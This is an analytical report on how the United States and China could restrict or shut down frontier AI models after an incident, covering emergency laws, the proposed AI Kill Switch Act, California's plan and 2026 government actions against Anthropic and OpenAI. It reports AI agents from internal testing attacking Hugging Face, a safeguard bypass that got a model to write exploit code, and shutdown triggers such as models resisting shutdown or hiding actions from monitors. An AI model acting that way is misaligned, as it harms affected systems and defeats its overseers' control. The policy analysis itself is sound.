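The right comparison for an AI incident depends largely on whether it kills people. A first deadly AI accident would be a scandal almost by definition, so the famous industrial disasters would be a reasonable comparison. A near miss inside a laboratory would be more like the hundreds of forgotten accidents.

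### Predictions for China

The predictions in the table are for an incident that involves a Chinese developer's model and kills more than 30 people in China, the usual threshold for an "especially serious" accident. The percentages are rough judgements.

| Period | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | If the harm is sudden and visible, a central official or team takes public charge within two days | 90% | Only the company or the province is in charge after two days |
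| First days and weeks | If the harm is scattered, more than two weeks pass between the first warning to the company or local government and open central action | 60% | Dated records show open central action within two weeks |
| First months | Regulators order checks of AI developers across the country within a month | 85% | Only the company responsible faces checks |
| First months | Other leading developers keep their main services open, or reopen them within three months | 80% | A general halt lasts longer than three months |
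| First year | An inquiry or court finds that the company or local officials hid or delayed information | 65% | A year passes without such a finding |
| First two years | A binding rule on safety covers training or internal use, not only public services | 60% | The rules still cover only public services |
| First three years | No leading private developer comes under state ownership or management | 80% | A state body gains a majority stake or appoints the managers |

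The prediction for scattered harm is only 60% because Beijing has closer contact with AI developers than it had with a dairy or a district hospital. A higher figure would also be reasonable, since in the Sanlu case and both epidemics more than three weeks passed between a local warning and open central action.

After one AI accident, Beijing would be more likely to intervene harshly but leave the company private, as it did with Ant and DiDi, than to take it over, as Shanxi did with its private coal mines. This prediction would be less certain after a second or third disaster. Shanxi's takeover followed years of deaths, and by then few people outside the industry were willing to defend the private owners.

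If nobody dies, most of these probabilities should be much lower. Nationwide checks within a month would be about as likely as not, and the chance of a public finding of concealment would be perhaps 20%, because the authorities could keep the matter private.

If Beijing publicly blames a foreign model or attacker, there is a 70% chance that the new restrictions would fall mainly on foreign products and overseas contacts and that Chinese developers would receive more state support. This forecast would be wrong if, within the first year, Beijing restricted training by Chinese developers more tightly than foreign software.

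## The legal powers an American government could use

China's emergency law lets officials suspend business activities that could make an accident worse. The United States has no general power of this kind that clearly covers AI. After a serious incident, a president would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for trade, war production, telephones and power stations. Orders under some of these laws can take effect within a day. A president could use the laws to cut off foreign users, freeze foreign-owned property or end government contracts, but none clearly lets a president stop an American company from training a model on computers inside the country.

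### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is probably the quickest tool. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The requirement can also cover giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export". Commerce can impose the requirement through a general rule or by a letter to a single company. The act has no expiry date.

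Commerce used this power against Anthropic in June 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but the company switched the models off for every customer. An order that covers only foreigners can therefore shut a model down for everyone if the company can't quickly tell which users are foreign. This effect should weaken as companies learn to check nationality.

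Export controls don't cover American engineers who train a model on American servers, because nothing leaves the country and no foreigner gains access. The Commerce Department could still slow a laboratory down by barring its foreign researchers from the work. The controls also do little once a model's weights are public, since the rules generally exempt published technology.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

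The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. All of this can be done in a single day, without asking Congress.

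On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The ruling left intact the president's power to block or prohibit transactions, so he could still ban a Chinese model or freeze the American assets of a foreign AI company.

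The law's two foreign conditions are the bigger obstacle. If an American model escapes from an American laboratory, the threat did not come from abroad. The president's lawyers could argue that foreign spies might steal the model and that the company has foreign shareholders. Even if both were true, a judge could reasonably doubt that they justified stopping all of the company's work. IEEPA also has an exception for information and informational materials. Two federal courts relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and an AI company could argue that it also covers the text its model produces.

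### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate scarce materials and facilities, offer financial support and demand information from industry.

During COVID-19 the government used most of these powers to increase supplies at home. On 27 March 2020 Trump told his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, and twelve days later the Department of Health and Human Services announced an order for 30,000. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act's allocation power to keep masks and gloves in the country. In late April Trump invoked the act to keep meat-processing plants open.

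President Biden also used the act in October 2023, issuing an order that required companies to report on the training of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could restore the requirement, which would be degree 1 on the scale of state control. A president might also use the allocation power to reserve a data centre for government work, displacing a company's training run. Nobody has tested this use of the power in court, and a judge might doubt that a law for increasing production allows it.

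The government can no longer use the act to take over a laboratory. The original law let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Even the remaining powers are temporary. The Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of a stopgap law. Trump signed the law on 2 September, and it renewed authorities until 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The signed law probably extended the Defense Production Act, because Trump invoked the act for oil production on 22 October, after the earlier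 extension had expired, as Reuters reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

If Congress missed the December deadline, existing priority contracts would continue, but agencies could not issue new ones. The law firm Haynes Boone explained this in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* during the 2025 lapse. If an AI accident happened during such a gap, the president would lack one of his main economic powers until Congress acted.

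### Communications and electricity

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control in a national emergency, with compensation for the owners. To do the same with wire communication, which would include most of the internet's cables, the president must first proclaim that the country is at war or under threat of war. Franklin Roosevelt used the section to control radio after the attack on Pearl Harbor. No president has used it to shut down internet services.

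A government could try to use section 706 to cut a data centre's connections, which might stop a model there from attacking other systems. But this power requires a state or threat of war, and an accident at an American company is neither. It is also doubtful whether a data centre counts as a communications facility, because training mostly takes place inside it.

The Energy Department has two emergency powers over the electricity grid. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, it can order utilities to generate or deliver electricity during a shortage. The department has recently used it to keep old power stations running. The other power, which Congress added in 2015, fits an AI attack better. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can give orders to the owners, operators and users of critical electrical equipment for 15 days at a time. The emergency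 must involve a physical attack, a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a malicious electronic act that endangers the grid.

If an AI system were attacking power stations, the secretary could plausibly order a utility to cut off the data centre running it, and this would stop training as well. If the system had only copied itself to other servers, the grid would be in no danger and the power would not apply. (Whether cutting the electricity would actually stop a model is a separate, technical question.)

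### Procurement and pressure

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. A 2018 law lets officials remove a product from federal systems if it poses a supply-chain risk, normally after giving the supplier 30 days to respond. A separate law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems with less notice. Congress wrote both laws with foreign sabotage in mind, so the Pentagon's legal authority was uncertain when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026.

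Exclusion from federal contracts can be expensive for a company, especially if other government contractors drop it too. But a company willing to lose its federal business could still train models and sell them to private customers.

The government could also use criminal law. If a model has broken into someone's computers, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to seize equipment as evidence, possibly within hours. The seizure could stop a training run that uses the same machines. But a warrant is for gathering evidence, and investigators could not use it to keep a whole company closed.

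An official might achieve more by phoning a company than by using formal legal powers. Frontier AI companies depend on the federal government for contracts, export licences and goodwill, and they would rather pause voluntarily than fight it after people have died. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework for AI models a de facto licensing system. Such informal pressure has no clear legal limits, which makes it useful in an emergency but hard for a company to challenge.

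### Courts, Congress and the states

The main precedent on presidential seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June because Congress had not given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he defies Congress, and somewhere in between when Congress has done neither. An AI shutdown now falls mostly in the middle category. If Congress voted against granting a shutdown power, a president who then ordered a shutdown would have a weaker legal case.

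Judges have also become more sceptical of officials who find large new powers in old laws. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the government must show clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more reached the same result by reading the law in the ordinary way, so six justices read an emergency law narrowly without agreeing on a general rule.

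AI companies could also claim that an order violates their freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and another held a year later that the government may still regulate what code does. The claim is weaker for model weights than for source code because people can't read weights as an expression of ideas. A developer that wanted to publish an open-weight model would probably have the best claim, while a company whose agent was disrupting hospitals would have a weak one.

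Congress can pass a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress can limit the Defense Production Act more easily, by declining to renew it. Oversight is likely to become stricter in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

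States can sue the federal government, as twelve did over the tariffs, and they can decline to follow its example. In March 2026 the Office of the Governor of California (2026) ordered the state's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If the officer finds a designation improper, California's departments can keep buying from the designated company. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) that many saw the order as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

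These checks would be weakest in the first weeks after an incident. Judges are reluctant to second-guess a president on national security, especially when the evidence is secret. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that threatened TikTok with a ban, and gave considerable weight to the government's fears about Chinese access to data. In that case, though, Congress had approved the measure. Export orders are particularly hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

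A company can also win its case too late. Truman kept control of the steel mills for most of the 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled. The lower courts that rejected Trump's tariffs paused their rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the first of the tariffs lasted about a year. An unlawful order that took as long to overturn as the tariffs could erase the entire American lead of six to nine months over China.

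### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two proposals would replace some of this improvisation with a specific power. The first, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026.

The bill has two main coverage tests. The computing power used to develop the model must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. The company must also offer the model to others through a hosted service or a similar arrangement. The cost test would cover only very large models. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 to $3 an hour, Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 implies a computing cost of roughly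 $90 million to $140 million, compared with about $10 million for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These figures exclude failed experiments, which might count toward the $100 million.

An order could follow any of four kinds of incident:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system;
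- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days. The secretary would consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order and would have to report to Congress afterwards. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force during reconsideration. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. For a company that barely met the revenue test, the higher fine would be more than ten times the model's daily revenue.

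The bill has a large gap because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", yet the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The power to stop training is also uncertain, because the listed actions include shutting down the model and cutting off users but not halting a training run. The secretary could argue that the list only gives examples, but a company could reply that a model still in training has no customers and falls outside the bill.

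On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### California's proposal

California's report of 16 November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The power is meant for companies that refuse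 to act on their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The California plan would therefore allow action before anyone was harmed, whereas the federal bill allows it only after an incident. The California plan also deals more directly with development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the plan would require independent testing during training and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

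None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on a shutdown power. Governor Gavin Newsom, who commissioned the report, had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The federal government could also block the plan. The original version of a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new duties on AI audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed leaving stricter state laws in place. Even without federal interference, a company might dispute California's authority over a model running in Texas or Virginia.

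### Whether to have a standing shutdown power

The best argument for a standing power is that a president would probably act after a disaster even without one. With a clear law, officials would know who decides, the company would know how to appeal and Congress would receive a report. Lieu said in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that he wants the government to have "clear authority and process". The requirement to build and maintain a way to shut down a model would also be useful even if no official ever ordered a shutdown.

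One argument against a power to order shutdowns is that a president could abuse it. The homeland security secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so a president could use a vague incident as an excuse to punish a company he disliked. A mistaken shutdown could also hurt hospitals or banks that depended on the model. Critics of the bill that Newsom vetoed feared it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. Under H.R. 9917, the same department would receive incident reports and issue shutdown orders, so a company might decide that a strange event had been part of a test and not report it.

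A narrow standing power still looks better than stretching export controls or the Defense Production Act, which were designed for other purposes and offer little guidance on when to stop. But H.R. 9917 sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it when the danger is over. Having orders expire after a few weeks unless a court approves an extension would remove much of the risk of abuse without slowing the first response.

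### The powers on the scale of state control

The table shows which degrees of control each power could support. Degree 0, voluntary promises, needs no legal power.

| Power | 1: reporting | 2: permission | 3: orders to restrict or stop | 4: state direction | Training inside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Limited | For exports and foreign users | For exports and foreign users | No | Only by excluding foreign staff |
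| IEEPA | If there is a foreign interest | If there is a foreign interest | If there is a foreign interest | No | Doubtful for an American company |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | No | Indirectly, by allocating compute | Partly, by setting priorities | Possible but untested |
| Section 706 | No | No | For communications facilities | For communications facilities | Very doubtful |
| Grid powers | No | No | Indirectly, by cutting electricity | No | Only if the grid is in danger |
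| Procurement exclusions | No | No | Only for government systems and contracts | No | No |
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| California's plan (proposed) | Yes | Partly, through independent testing | Yes | No | Probably, within the state's reach |

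## What Washington did about frontier AI in 2026

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government restricted access to the newest models of two leading AI companies, using an export letter in one case and a request in the other. Nobody had been hurt in either case, but the two episodes are the best direct evidence of how American officials act when they are worried about a model.

### The export directive of 12 June

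Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and took effect at once.

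Lutnick did not explain the danger. He cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Most foreign users have no connection to either country's military. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls a worldwide restriction on those grounds unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. An Anthropic customer sued on similar grounds on 23 June.

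Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. A single letter had led Anthropic to withdraw a major commercial product worldwide in about seven hours.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should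 be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company was already offering them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong.

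Few officials seem to have reviewed the order beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would take part in the decision on an ordinary export licence. Kessler would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He insisted that the decision was based on the government's own assessment, not on a phone call.

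The Commerce Department retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

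- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to important new models and some of its computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Although the ban was short, it left the government with advance access to models, a flow of reports and the ability to threaten Anthropic with restrictions again.

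### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the letter arrived. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The designations prevented defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

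Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In California, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In August the court struck down the designation it was reviewing, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority considered Anthropic's motives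 irrelevant.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges still thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since they all train their models and most teach them to refuse some requests.

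On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation has been in force for nine months, and Anthropic's win in California did not restore its defence business.

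In March, officials punished Anthropic for limiting what the government could do with its model. The Pentagon's complaint had little to do with safety. In June, officials restricted the company because they thought other people could do too much with one of its models. In both cases, they wanted to make the final decision about who may use a model and for what.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied the next day by offering GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

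OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve individual customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default. The general release followed in July.

OpenAI also faced restrictions, two weeks after the export directive, although it had no comparable feud with officials. This weakens the theory that the directive was simply an attack on Anthropic. Kahn reports that some observers saw it that way, and senior officials had criticised the company in public. OpenAI was treated more gently, however, since officials raised their concerns before the launch and no existing customer lost a service.

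### Voluntary review and the unpublished framework

Officials imposed both restrictions while they were designing a voluntary system for reviewing new models. On 2 June, Trump had ordered them to create it in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials can help choose.

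The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence for two of them. This did not formally contradict the order, which left each department's existing powers unchanged. But a review is less voluntary if a company that declines it may receive a letter like Anthropic's. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the order.

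The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order. Developers can decline to take part, the order itself does not define a covered model, and the review period may be too short to find the risks. The review also focuses on cybersecurity, so it might miss a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

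On 5 June Trump also told the national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. Some of the agencies that judge whether a model is safe to release are therefore also eager to use it, and they might be reluctant to recommend halting a model their own analysts depended on.

Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework for these reviews, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Conner, who called the framework de facto licensing, lists basic questions that outsiders can't answer, including which models it covers and whether companies subject to it may share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

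Conner's label is fair if companies believe they can't release a model without approval, and OpenAI's behaviour in June suggests that at least one did. The label would be too strong if a company could skip the review and face nothing worse than a complaint, but no company is publicly known to have tried.

### The response to the summer's incidents

The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was far more serious than the Amazon report, but Washington responded more slowly and mildly. The Commerce Department is not known to have given OpenAI an order like the one Anthropic received. Members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack.

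On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Such investigations can produce evidence and perhaps a lawsuit, but they are too slow to stop a dangerous model.

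Strangely, a modest flaw in a model's safeguards led to a global shutdown, while a real break-in did not. The reason is probably partly legal. Foreigners were using Fable 5, which gave officials a reason to invoke export law, whereas OpenAI had not yet released the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may also have contributed, or the disruption in June may have made officials more cautious. Two cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered, but they show that the strength of a federal response is a poor guide to how serious an incident was.

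The main federal response came on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

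On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* takes from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring models, partly to ensure that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
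| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The second commitment addresses the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack fairly directly. But the standards are internal, and a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Since the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps informal pressure rather than a legal penalty.

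### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) attributes the December meeting to the administration's Super Intelligence task force, so the task force now oversees the accord in practice.

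Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to give orders to private companies. To stop a model, the Force would need action from the Commerce Department or another department with suitable legal powers. But companies and officials now have an obvious person to call, and the Force would be a natural centre for coordination in an emergency, much as the CAC would be in China.

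An intelligence official is a somewhat odd choice to manage accidents, because his agencies, like the MSS, might look for a foreign enemy first and are used to secrecy. The December meeting gave a small preview of how the Force might handle public information. Officials and companies jointly repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, posed no immediate and widespread threat. That may well be true, but outsiders would find it hard to check.

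### Who gained control

The table places each step on the scale of state control. It gives both degrees for arrangements that were voluntary on paper but backed by pressure.

| Step | Degree | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations, March | 3, for defence work only | Defense Department |
| Executive order on voluntary review, 2 June | 0 | NSA and the White House cyber office |
| Export directive, 12 June | 3 | Commerce Department |
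| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | 0 on paper, 2 in practice | White House cyber and science offices |
| Terms for lifting the directive, 30 June | 0 on paper, 1 in practice | Commerce Department |
| Unpublished review framework | 0 on paper, 2 if companies feel they must wait for approval | NSA and the White House cyber office |
| Accord, 29 September, and its deadlines | 0 | Company boards and auditors, with the Force overseeing |
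| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | No new legal power | Director of National Intelligence |

On one reading of this record, control over frontier AI is moving to the White House and the security agencies by informal means. An intelligence agency now decides which models deserve special treatment, and the head of the intelligence community manages relations with the companies. Officials have approved a company's customers one by one. They did this without a vote in Congress, and partly through letters and a framework that the public could not read. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules.

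Washington can also be read as leaving control of frontier AI to the companies. Trump's order ruled out using the review as a basis for compulsory licensing. The export directive ended in less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in July. The accord leaves the companies in charge of their own safety controls, even though one of them had lost control of its agents. By December the only binding federal restriction left from these episodes was the Pentagon's designation, which does not stop Anthropic from selling outside defence work.

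The US government has gained real influence over when the best models are released and who gets them first, at least for models that are good at hacking. The companies still decide what to train, how to test it internally and when to stop. This division is awkward because the July attack came from internal testing, where the government has gained the least influence.

The next disputed release should show how strong the government's influence is. If the NSA objects to a model and the company releases it anyway without consequences, the second reading would be much more plausible. If the company waits for months without a written order, Conner's description of the system as licensing would be hard to dispute.

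### After a far worse incident

If an American company's model killed more than 30 people in the United States, the first change would be a faster response. The company would probably withdraw the model within hours. If it hesitated, officials could send a letter, as they have already done effectively on a Friday afternoon. There is perhaps a 90% chance that the model would be unavailable to the general public within a week. A formal federal order would be about as likely as not, since a request may be enough.

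The Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House could all claim to lead the response. The Force should make it easier to settle who coordinates them, but it has never handled an emergency. If the deaths came from a cyberattack on, say, a hospital network, the existing arrangements would work fairly well, because the officials involved already know the companies and understand hacking. A biological accident would be harder to handle, because the review framework concentrates on cyber abilities and the health agencies have had little part in it.

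Officials have less experience stopping AI development than restricting access to it. Every case in 2026 concerned the use of a finished model, not a training run. No company openly defied them. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in court but obeyed the export directive the same evening. So it is unclear what the government would do if a company insisted its model was safe and kept training. Informal pressure would probably work, but a court might be more willing to protect such a company than one that had only lost some foreign users.

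Congress would also face much stronger pressure to act. There is perhaps a 50% chance that within a year it would pass a law creating a clear federal shutdown power. That is higher than after the Hugging Face attack, but the companies would lobby hard and both parties worry about falling behind China. The government seems unlikely to take over the ownership or management of a leading laboratory within three years, at around 5%, because it can get most of the access it wants without doing so.

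A restriction imposed after many deaths would probably last much longer than June's export directive. Anthropic could end that directive quickly because it had a specific flaw to fix and could measure whether the fix worked. After a disaster that nobody fully understood, no simple test would show that the model was safe again, and few officials would want to sign the letter that brought it back.

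## Reporting and concealment of AI incidents in China

The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a weakness in one of them. Chinese officials depend less on such tip-offs, because Chinese law requires companies to report many security incidents within hours. The law requires much less disclosure to anyone else. The disclosure lag, the time between an incident or its discovery and others learning of it, therefore varies a lot with the audience. The authorities should hear about a qualifying incident on the same day. The Chinese public learns of it when officials issue a warning, which they must do promptly, though the law sets no fixed deadline. No general rule requires China to tell foreign governments, since AI has no equivalent of the treaties on nuclear accidents and epidemics.

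### Deadlines for companies

The CAC's measures on reporting network security incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services through one, including every AI company with a public product. A company must report any incident above the lowest of the four severity levels. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) lists a leak of more than one million people's personal information as an example of a reportable incident. The deadlines below come from the English text in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

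| Whose system | First report | Next report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | To the responsible security authority and the police, within 1 hour | To the national authorities within half an hour, for the two highest levels |
| Central government agencies and the bodies under them | To the agency's own cyberspace office, within 2 hours | To the CAC within 1 hour, for the two highest levels |
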